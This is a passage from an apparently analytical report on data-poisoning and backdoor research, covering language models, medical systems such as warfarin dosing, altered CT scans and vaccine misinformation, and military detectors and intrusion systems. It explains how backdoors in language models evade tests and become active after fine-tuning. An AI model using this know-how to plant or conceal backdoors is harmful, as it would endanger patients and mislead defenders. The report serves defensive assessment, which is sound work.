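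*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a model of a single artificial neuron. In this model, the success of a backdoor depends on π × α⁴, where π is the poisoned share of one class of examples and α is the strength of the trigger. The paper presents this as the theoretical counterpart of the result by Souly and colleagues. The formula explains how a very small poisoned share can be enough, but success still falls with the share if the trigger stays the same. It therefore doesn't explain why the language models tested by Souly and colleagues needed the same number of poisoned documents at every size, with no change of trigger.

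A high percentage of clean documents can mislead anyone buying or collecting data. A collection of a billion documents that is 99.999% clean still contains 10,000 bad ones, which is 40 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer only in German. Every list was a reply to a user with the same first name, and none contained a German word. Earlier research had shown that such text can pass a model's habits to a copy of that model. Here, a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts with the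 name and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. The team trained another copy on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as training on the mixture had taken, and it never answered in German either. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The team trained it to read the digits 0 to 4 as sevens when they carried a mark, then tested whether it also misread other digits with the mark, which had not been poisoned in training. With 500 poisoned pictures, the network misread 9.8% of those other digits as sevens. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked pictures of 0 to 4, it misread 60.5%. In this case the clean data spread an existing fault to more digits, since the network misread marked digits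 from 0 to 4 almost every time with or without the extra pictures.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by confusion between two clues. In the poisoned lists, the task (continue these numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can attribute the German habit to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent clue, and the habit then stays hidden in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The team wrote this as a simple statistical model, in which the fraction of the habit that appears in conversation is:

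1 / ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + q·k) )

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how much the clean examples have in common with the poisoned ones, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything except the trigger). The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise the result above about 6%, so the formula also implies that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

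The experiments broadly agree with the formula. In the German test, one model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. However, the formula does not predict that a very large number of poisoned examples can work alone, as about 50,000 did in another model. All the language models in the study were small, and the team tested only fine-tuning.

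The finding still matters for hospitals and armed forces that first test a supplier's data in isolation, as NCSC-NZ advises. A trial model trained only on the new batch may look harmless, but a model trained on that batch and similar records of the buyer's own could have a backdoor.

### How an average hides a failing group

A finished model normally has to pass a test on cases it has not seen. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model is wrong in 10% of cases, and an attacker poisons it against a group that makes up 0.5% of patients. The error rate in that group rises from 10% to 60%. The overall error rate then rises by:

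0.005 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points

If the hospital tests the model on 2,000 randomly chosen cases, the result will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points

So the damage is little more than a third of the ordinary noise. The hospital would expect about 200 errors before the attack and 205 after it, while chance alone commonly moves the count by 13 in either direction. The hospital would need a test of about 57,600 cases to bring the standard error down to half the size of the damage. Running the old and new models on the same 2,000 patients would remove some of the noise, but routine retraining could also cause five extra errors.

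A test of the affected group alone can detect the poisoning with few cases. With 20 patients from the group, poisoning raises the expected number of errors from two to 12. An unpoisoned model would make 12 or more errors less than once in ten million such tests. Even the original 2,000 cases should include about ten patients from the group, with six errors instead of one. An analyst who looked at those ten separately would probably suspect a problem.

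Testers may struggle to know which group to check. Age, sex, ethnicity, scanner type, hospital and diagnosis can be combined into thousands of groups, and with ten patients in each, the model will do badly on some by chance. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and Severi (2020) introduced attacks on a group within the data and called them "extremely stealthy" because the errors occur on natural, unaltered cases. They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop such an attack. However, *Fragile Giants* (2024) notes that groups defined by a meaningful property, which are the ones a real attacker would care about, are harder to poison than groups chosen for mathematical convenience.

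All these calculations assume that the test answers are true. Developers often set aside a random part of a data archive as the test and train the model on the rest. If the archive contains false labels, some of them end up in the test, and the model scores a point each time it reproduces one.

### Why a test without the trigger finds nothing

A backdoor is harder to find than a failing group, because a larger test doesn't help. A test's result is an average over its cases. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor adds no errors, whether the test has 2,000 cases or two million.

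In experiments, poisoned models have performed almost normally on ordinary tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors in several simple classifiers worked on 96.7% to 100% of inputs with the trigger. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. None of the finished agents ran the harmful command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. Seddik and Seddik's theory predicts a change in clean accuracy proportional to π², which is close to zero when the poisoned share π is small.

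Testers can rarely find the trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word phrases, and even a close guess may reveal nothing. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled their trigger, the poisoned models almost always behaved normally. But close guesses sometimes help. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a poisoned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 15.7% of questions when the trigger was present and to 9.5% when the instructions only resembled it. An unpoisoned model given those similar instructions gave such answers to 5.0%.

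Even a tester who knew the trigger could miss the backdoor by testing the model before it was fine-tuned. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned seldom ran the harmful command straight after their first training, because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and the success rate of the more effective trigger in the largest model then reached 92.0%. A developer who found nothing in the downloaded model and then fine-tuned it on trusted data would have activated the backdoor after the test.

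## What have poisoning experiments on medical AI shown?

Researchers have corrupted dosing formulas, language models and image-reading systems so that they gave dangerous answers, but no patient's care depended on them. The damage varied widely. One study found about five more harmful answers per hundred, while in another, a model that had almost always supported vaccination did so only a fifth of the time after poisoning. Much of the variation probably comes from how much of the data the attacker controlled.

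### Warfarin doses

An early medical test used the blood thinner warfarin. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, started from a public dataset of 5,700 patients and sampled 1,400 records. They used a third of the sample, about 470 records, to train models that predict a weekly dose from a patient's background, genes and other medicines. The models were linear regressions, which multiply each fact about the patient by a weight and add up the results. Training chooses the weights mainly by minimising the mean squared error:

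MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ )²

Here f(xᵢ) is the predicted dose for patient i, and yᵢ is the recorded dose. Because the formula squares each error, an error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the total. A modest number of badly wrong records can therefore shift the doses predicted for everyone else.

The team tried several shares of false records, up to 20% of the training data. At 20%, half of the patients' doses changed by at least 139% under LASSO, a common type of regression, and a tenth changed by at least 359%. Under ridge regression, another common type, the figures were 151% and 460%. The team calls the 139% an average in its summary, but it is the median in the detailed results. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a rise of 139% would take it to about 72 mg. With 8% of the records poisoned, the median change was 75%. Given the size of the training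 set, 8% is about 40 false records and 20% is just under 120.

This was availability poisoning, and a hospital would probably notice it quickly. Anyone who tried the model on a few past patients would see absurd doses, and doctors check warfarin patients with regular blood tests. The attacker in the main experiment knew the training data and the model, but secrecy would not have helped much. When the team designed the false records using a different sample of patients, the attack did slightly more damage.

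Jagielski and colleagues also built a defence called TRIM. It fits the model to the data, keeps the records that fit it best, refits the model to those records, and repeats until the result settles. Across the study's datasets, which also covered loans and house prices, TRIM usually kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's, while older methods sometimes did worse than no defence. TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are false. It may also discard honest records of unusual patients, because they fit the general pattern badly too. In warfarin dosing, a standard dose is most dangerous for those patients.

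*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again, with only 2% of the data poisoned. The poisoning still gave more patients an unacceptable dose, but a refined version of the TRIM defense prevented much of the harm.

### Altered scans

False data can also mislead a sound model while it is in use. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained one neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Each network redraws a small block of the scan to fit the surrounding anatomy. The altered scan shows the wrong anatomy, so even a perfect reader would reach the wrong diagnosis, whereas any driver can still read a stop sign with stickers on it.

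Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience each read 80 scans, not knowing that tumours had been added to 30 of them and removed from another 30. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans. A prize-winning screening model found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Mirsky and colleagues write that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but their counts show four exceptions.

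Warning the radiologists about the attack helped a little. In a second trial of 20 scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, apparently because those averages include the screening model's results as well as the three radiologists'. The warned radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for fakes, so a doctor who suspected tampering might hesitate to report it.

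Removing a tumour from a scan is probably more dangerous than adding one. The radiologists thought that every patient with an added tumour needed follow-up and that a third needed an immediate biopsy or operation. A biopsy would cause distress and some risk, but it would also show that there was no cancer. If a tumour is removed from the scan, the patient is sent home and doctors have no reason to look again.

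The team also connected a device to a hospital's radiology network, with the hospital's permission, and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital sent its scans unencrypted, and its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said this was normal. This test, the closest any of these experiments came to a working hospital, showed that an intruder could reach the scans. The diagnostic results, however, came from archived scans of people whose care was not at stake.

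### Vaccine misinformation in training text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, asked how much false medical text it takes to corrupt a language model. They used The Pile, a public training collection that includes medical research, web pages and computer code. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appear more than 14 million times in The Pile. They then used an existing chatbot to write false articles and replaced some of the training text with them.

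In the first round, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one of them on clean text. For the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted field than the clean one, and TechSpot reports that they also did so on other medical subjects.

In the second round, the team trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text that included false articles about vaccines. They reduced the number of false articles step by step. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the tokens, or about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

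Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that harmful content rose by 4.8% at that level but gives no starting rate, so the figure could mean 4.8 percentage points or a relative rise of about a twentieth. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. A relative rise would have taken the rate from about 6.7% to 7%, and the team would have needed tens of thousands of answers from each model to detect it, but they reviewed hundreds by hand. The figure must therefore be in percentage points, which suggests that harmful answers rose from two or three in a hundred to about seven.

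Someone who asked the poisoned model 20 questions about vaccines would get about one extra harmful answer. That could matter a great deal for a system with millions of users, but the headline on Tangermann's article exaggerates the effect by calling the whole model "compromised". The evidence at the lowest dose is also fairly weak. Carew, summarising the study for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Carew also notes that the team tested only one training dataset.

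Unpoisoned models also make many mistakes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, then a leading model, summarized 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 42% contained invented information. Summarizing visits is a different task from answering questions about vaccines, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but a hospital trying to detect a five-point rise in errors caused by poisoning would have to distinguish it from ordinary errors like these.

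### Why the medical exams missed it

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which were sets of exam and research questions with fixed answers, such as those in American medical licensing exams. Few of the questions were likely to be about the poisoned topics, so a fault limited to vaccines would hardly change the score. The models were also very small, and models of that size usually do little better than guessing on licensing questions. If that was true of these models, poisoning could not have lowered their scores much.

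*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* tested three common remedies, and none made a significant difference. The researchers told a poisoned model to follow medical evidence and avoid harm, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The paper's supplement notes that none of the models had learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished chatbot. The samples were also small. If poisoning adds only five harmful answers per hundred, a remedy would have to remove most of them for the improvement to be detectable in a few hundred answers.

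### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with a check on the model's answers. The check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each medical fact as two terms and the relation between them, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. Their graph had 21,706 terms and 416,302 facts taken from medical literature. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into statements of the same form. A second program then finds the closest terms in the graph, matching "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma", for example, and looks for the stated relation between them. If the graph does not contain that relation, the check flags the answer as potentially harmful.

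The check flagged about 92 of every 100 harmful passages (a recall of 91.9%). About 20 of every 100 passages it flagged were harmless (a precision of 80.3%). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 85.7%.

Precision depends on how common harmful passages are, and they were very common in this test. The supplement gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. That fits the other figures only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, harmful answers would be much rarer. Suppose 70 answers in 1,000 are harmful, as in the poisoned vaccine model:

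Harmful answers flagged: 0.919 × 70 ≈ 64

Harmless answers flagged: 0.56 × 930 ≈ 521

Only about one flagged answer in nine would be harmful. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers a pharmacist should read first, but if it blocked every flagged answer, it would lose more than half of the good ones. The graph must also be correct and up to date. The check would flag a new treatment missing from the graph as misinformation, and anyone who could edit the graph could poison the check.

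### Poisoned fine-tuning

The largest effects on language models came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o on either clean or poisoned medical examples. The clean version recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned version in 20.4%. Poisoning also raised the share of cases in which the model suggested a harmful drug combination from 0.5% to 60.2%. It did not markedly lower scores on general medical benchmarks.

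The attacker in this experiment had far more influence than the one in the vaccine study by Alber and colleagues, because fine-tuning datasets are small and specialised. The result is most relevant to hospitals that let a contractor prepare those datasets, and has little relevance to hospitals that use a finished model without changing it.

Anyone who thought to look for the fault would find it easily. Given ten questions about whether a patient should have a vaccine, the clean model would recommend it in about ten answers and the poisoned model in about two. The benchmarks missed the fault because their questions covered other topics.

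An earlier version of the study appeared as *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) has a similar title, but the researchers planted false medical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's parameters, not by poisoning its training data. They tested the method on 1,025 facts.

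### Poisoned medical libraries

With retrieval, a false document does harm only if the system finds it and the model then believes it:

P(harmful answer) = P(document retrieved) × P(model follows it, once retrieved)

Reported success rates are easy to misread because they depend on which cases a study counts. If a system retrieves the false document for 20% of relevant questions and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, the attack affects 16% of relevant questions. A study that counted only the cases where the system retrieved the document could accurately report 80%. Readers comparing these rates need to know which cases they cover and how many competing documents the system could have retrieved instead.

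The second factor can also be low, because a model's own medical knowledge offers some protection. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studied systems that retrieve both images and text, found that models can correct plain factual errors in documents. The team therefore wrote misinformation that stayed within the real ambiguity of medical diagnosis, and paired it with altered images that made the system more likely to retrieve it. This reduced diagnostic accuracy, and the attacker needed only limited knowledge of what else the database contained.

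A hospital system normally opens the record of the patient in question, so it will almost certainly retrieve a false entry there, whereas in a large library the entry would compete with other documents. The model is also less likely to correct the entry, because general medical knowledge can show that a drug does not treat a disease but not whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. False entries in individual records may therefore be more dangerous than the library experiments suggest, although each entry affects only one person.

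### Backdoors in medical imaging

Researchers have studied backdoors in medical image models for several years. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an attack tested on three medical image datasets, and argues that the remaining need is for detection software that a hospital's security staff could install and use.

More recent work studies medical foundation models. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts only the "prompt", which here means a small set of learned values that steers a fixed model towards a task. A hospital might get a prompt from a company it hired to adapt the model, or download one from a public site. Comparing the main model's digital fingerprint with the developer's would not detect the attack, because the attack does not change that file.

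*BAPLe++* assumes that the attacker can also put the trigger into the images the model later reads. In a hospital, someone with that much access could instead remove the tumour from the scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did. That would mislead the radiologist as well as the model, whereas a trigger leaves the tumour visible. An image backdoor is therefore most dangerous where no doctor looks at the image, or where the doctor looks only at cases the model has flagged. A trigger that occurs naturally in certain patients' scans would also be more useful to an attacker, because nobody would have to alter an image.

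### Eight scenarios

Abtahi used 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to construct eight scenarios of attacks on health care. None of the scenarios is an actual incident or an experiment.

| Scenario | Estimated time to detection | Abtahi's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology model misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model gives biased drug advice | 6–12 months | Medium |
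| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | More than a year | Medium |
| Fake patients fill records through AI note-takers | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage puts certain groups last | More than a year | Low |
| Vendor's medical foundation model arrives corrupted | More than a year | Medium |

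On Abtahi's scale, high confidence requires direct support from experiments relevant to health care, and no scenario gets that rating. Medium confidence means support from similar studies in related fields, and low confidence means extrapolation with significant uncertainty.

The detection times are expert judgement, as Abtahi acknowledges, and the paper gives their common range as 6 to 12 months in one place and 6 to 24 months in another. The reasoning behind them is plausible. A poisoned model that fails one ethnic group looks like a model with ordinary bias, transplant results take years to appear, and privacy rules can make it harder to compare patients across hospitals. But nobody has planted a fault in a hospital's system and timed how long the staff took to find it, so planners should treat these figures as estimates.

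### Are 100 to 500 samples enough?

Abtahi's central claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, whatever the size of its dataset. This goes well beyond the evidence, because most of the supporting experiments used general laboratory benchmarks, such as everyday photographs, standard language tasks or simulated feedback. Only some of the image studies used medical images.

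The best test of the idea does not support the lower end of the range. Souly and colleagues could make models write gibberish with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Attacks that train other language models to produce harder behaviours have needed 750 or more poisoned examples.

Alber and colleagues used medical misinformation with no trigger, and the smallest effective dose was about 2,000 articles. According to TechSpot, they estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text, would take 40,000 articles, also 20 times as many. Their estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data matters, the opposite of Abtahi's rule. Neither assumption has been tested for this kind of poison at that scale.

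Abtahi explains the rule by repetition. Three to five passes through the training data turn 250 false samples into 750 to 1,250 exposures, which Abtahi considers enough however much clean data there is. But training repeats the clean samples just as often, so the ratio of false to clean samples stays the same. Clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor because no clean sample contains its trigger.

That protection disappears in Abtahi's first scenario, where 250 to 300 images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in a chosen group of patients. The honest data already include people from that group. Suppose they make up 1% of the images and a tenth of them have pneumonia, which gives 1,000 correctly labelled examples. With 250 more labelled healthy, the simple formula for rare features gives the false label a probability of:

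250 / (1,000 + 250) = 20%

The model would still usually diagnose pneumonia. A dataset of 10,000 images with the same proportions would have only ten correct examples, and the same 250 false ones would raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis to 96%. So dataset size matters a great deal for this attack, unless the group is extremely rare or the attacker also adds a trigger.

The scenario about biased drug advice has a similar weakness. It assumes 100 to 200 poisoned examples among 1,000 to 5,000, or 2% to 20% of the data. In an earlier experiment with human preference ratings, the attack failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned, so an attack at the lower end of that range might not work.

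In a small dataset, even 100 samples may be more than an attacker needs. The warfarin models gave badly wrong doses after about 40 false records were added, because there were fewer than 500 genuine ones. Specialised medical datasets are often small, and Abtahi is right that one employee could add a few hundred records to one without much trouble. Hospitals can sensibly assume when planning their defences that a few hundred false records may be enough, but this is not an established threshold.

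### From wrong answers to harmed patients

None of these experiments measured harm to patients in a working hospital. Jagielski and colleagues calculated doses but did not give them to patients. Mirsky and colleagues tested radiologists, but the radiologists and the screening model read the scans separately, so the trial could not show whether a model's error would influence a doctor. In the study by Alber and colleagues, reviewers judged only whether a passage could harm someone who believed it.

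A wrong output injures a patient only if a clinician accepts it, acts on it, and fails to notice the mistake in time. The poisoning experiments did not measure how likely any of these steps is, and a related trial suggests that the probabilities may be hard to guess. Artsi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases, some of them with help from a language model. The model alone was 90% accurate, but the doctors who used it did not do significantly better than those who didn't. If doctors often reject good advice, they may reject poisoned advice too. But Artsi and colleagues also report that doctors who saw the model's suggestions tended to consider fewer diagnoses, which would make a false suggestion more dangerous.

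Testing a poisoned system on people who need treatment would be unethical, but researchers could have doctors use one in a simulated clinic, with realistic workloads and access to the patient's history, and count how many planted errors reach a prescription.

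## What is known about poisoning military AI?

Researchers have poisoned models that recognise military vehicles, classify radio signals and detect network intrusions, with very uneven results. In one study of intrusion detection, poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough to create a backdoor. In a study of vehicle recognition, the attack worked only about half the time even when 40% of the pictures were poisoned. These experiments used public, synthetic or simulated data, so they show what is possible in principle but are weak evidence about systems in service.

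### Vehicles in camera and radar images

An object detector learns from pictures in which someone has drawn a box around each object and labelled it. It finds objects and then classifies them, so a corrupted detector could miss a tank, classify it as a truck or detect tanks in an empty field. Resilience Media (2026) gives a hypothetical example from a US research programme, in which a certain insignia makes a model classify a soldier as a civilian.

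In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this type at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Because few military data sets are public, they made their own from 1,456 online pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured patch to some training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". Then they fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, and counted how often the patch made them report a truck.

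| Detector | Pictures poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The F1 score again combines recall and precision. Each success rate in the table is the best of nine runs with different patch sizes, and most runs did worse. For example, when 30% of the pictures were poisoned, YOLOv10's other eight runs all had success rates of 24% or less. A real attacker could not easily try nine versions on the defender's model and pick the best.

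Even these success rates make the attack look better than it was. The poisoned detectors often mistook objects for trucks just as frequently when there was no patch. A fairer measure of a backdoor subtracts those errors:

Effect of the trigger = P(attacker's answer, with trigger) − P(attacker's answer, without trigger)

Where the two rates were equal, the patch had no effect. The false labels had taught the detector that many tanks and cars were trucks, which is closer to availability poisoning than to a backdoor. Anyone who tested the detector on clean pictures would have noticed the errors.

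The small data set may be part of the reason. Forty per cent of the whole collection is only 582 pictures, and the training set was smaller than the whole collection. But the original version of the attack succeeded only 48.5% of the time on MS COCO, a general collection of 328,000 pictures, with 30% poisoned. Detectors seem harder to backdoor by this method than the road-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues poisoned.

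Liezenga and colleagues chose a patch because someone could attach one to a real tank, while altering the pixels inside a military camera would require breaking into a well-defended system. But they added the patches digitally, so they did not test whether a printed one would work outdoors. The vehicles also appear relatively large in their pictures, while a vehicle in drone or satellite footage may fill only a few pixels.

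Aircraft and satellites also use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes two poisoning tests on MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of military ground vehicles. In one, the researchers changed the background speckle in the training images so that it varied with the type of vehicle, but left the vehicle itself unchanged. The trained model correctly classified 99.86% of test images with the same alteration, but only 82.18% of clean ones. In the other, milder test, they altered a single feature of each image, and the model correctly classified 99.3% of altered images and 92.68% of clean ones.

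The model had partly learned to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. If a force tested the model on data set aside from the same altered archive, it would look almost perfect but then misclassify about 18 of every 100 vehicles in the field. A reviewer checking the labels would find nothing wrong, because the attack doesn't need false labels. The attacker also doesn't need to put a trigger in front of the sensor later, because the errors occur when the altered background is missing.

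Radar models may be especially prone to relying on background clutter. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a study of evasion, cites earlier findings that they do so even when nobody has tampered with the data. A force can cause this by accident if it photographs all its tanks on one test range and all its trucks on another.

Backdoor research on satellite photographs began some years ago, but much of it concerned land use. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) illustrates the attack with pictures from a public land-use data set, and classifying land use is a very different task from identifying a missile launcher.

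A related military task, recognising how a radio signal encodes its information, was easier to corrupt. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes simulations in which 5% of the training signals were poisoned and the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. The success rate stayed above 92% across a wide range of noise levels, and the model remained accurate on ordinary signals.

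### Network intrusions

An intrusion detector learns from records of network connections. Each record has figures such as how long the connection lasted and how much data it carried, with a label for normal traffic or a type of attack. A generally corrupted detector would miss intruders and raise false alarms, while a backdoored one would work normally except for letting through traffic with a certain feature.

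Venkatesan and colleagues presented a poisoning attack at a military communications conference in 2021. They targeted a model that detects network scanning, in which an intruder probes a network for weak points, and used synthetic traffic from a testbed called CyberVAN. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) reports that poisoning 20% of the data reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to below 50%. The attacker in this test knew the model's internal details, and such a large drop in accuracy would be hard to miss.

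In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with far less false data. The team, most of whom work for the defence and electronics company Thales, used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public set of connection records with more than 80 measurements each. Their unpoisoned model recognised normal traffic and some common attacks almost perfectly, though it sometimes confused two types of attack with each other. They poisoned the data so that the model would classify hostile traffic as normal when one of the measurements had been altered.

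Poisoning 0.001% of the data, or one record in 100,000, was enough to create a highly effective backdoor, and it barely changed the model's performance on clean data. Success depended heavily on which measurement served as the trigger. Some triggers worked almost every time with very little poisoned data, while others needed far more. The team tested only four types of attack, all common in the data set, so the results may not hold for rarer ones.

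An unpoisoned detector was also fairly easy to fool. Spelter and colleagues trained a comparison model on a small, trusted sample, then looked for the single alterations that most often made each model accept hostile traffic. The highest success rates on the poisoned and comparison models differed by only about 16 percentage points for one poisoned measurement and about 10 for another, so some of the danger implied by the headline success rate comes from ordinary evasion. Poisoning also affected how large the alteration had to be.

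The experiment mostly changed one figure in a record at a time. In real traffic the figures are linked, since longer pauses between messages also lengthen the whole connection, so an intruder might not be able to produce the exact record that fooled the model. But intruders control their own traffic, so they can easily present a trigger.

Retraining models to keep up with drift is a risk here too. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, identifies poisoning as the main threat during retraining, but only 12% of the studies it covered addressed poisoning.

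### Aircraft and ship tracks

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed through a system called ADS-B, and ships use a similar one called AIS. Tracking models learn usual routes from archives of these messages and can then predict where a craft will go next or flag one that behaves oddly. A corrupted model might mistake a bomber's approach for a normal airliner's route, or raise so many alarms about fishing boats that operators stop checking them.

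*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) explains that someone with an inexpensive programmable radio can broadcast invented aircraft or false positions over long distances. It focuses on changes that build up gradually, because these can mislead controllers without setting off an immediate alarm. Sending such false messages is an attack on live data. As with footage of dummy tanks, it damages the model itself only if someone later trains it on the stored messages. The same applies to the false ship positions that have appeared in real incidents.

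Poisoned training has received less attention. Luo and colleagues studied the poisoning of aircraft-tracking data in 2024. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) presented what the researchers believed was the first backdoor for models that predict the paths of other road users. They had to adapt the usual measures because a predicted path is a series of positions, not a class that is either right or wrong. A prediction can be off by one metre or a hundred, so a success rate means little unless the researchers also state how large an error counts as success.

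That experiment is only a rough guide to ships and aircraft. A self-driving car predicts movements a few seconds ahead on a marked road, while a naval analyst may want to know where a tanker will be tomorrow. This report's concern about ship tracks rests on analogy rather than a measured success rate.

### Maintenance and supply

Maintenance models learn from repair records and from sensor readings such as temperature and vibration. Supply models learn from past orders and use. A poisoned maintenance model might classify a failing engine as healthy, and a poisoned supply model might cause a base to receive too few spare parts.

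The evidence for this use is also indirect. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) describes a backdoor in models that classify measurements taken over time, with 10% of the training data poisoned. A model that sorts vibration readings into "healthy" and "about to fail" is of the same general kind. The warfarin experiments by Jagielski and colleagues are also relevant, because forecasting the need for parts can use the same regression methods as predicting doses. Neither study tested military equipment.

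A simple example shows how such an attack could work. Suppose a helicopter fleet recorded 60 pump failures in 6,000 flying hours and is planning an operation of 3,000 hours. The forecast is:

3,000 × 60 / 6,000 = 30 pumps

If someone relabels 15 of the failures as routine replacements, the forecast becomes:

3,000 × 45 / 6,000 = 22.5 pumps

The base would run about seven pumps short. In peacetime, mechanics would probably notice that pumps were failing more often than predicted, and planners would correct the forecast. Forecasts for conditions the fleet seldom experiences, such as constant flying in desert sand, are harder to correct because there are few untampered records and nobody can check the forecasts against actual failures until the operation has begun.

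### The Swedish and RAND assessments

Two official or government-linked studies have assessed attacks on military AI, and their findings differ mostly because they concern different kinds of attack. *Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems* (2023), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), found that poisoning can work. In 2022, the American research organisation RAND concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects, a form of evasion, are less of a threat than academic papers imply.

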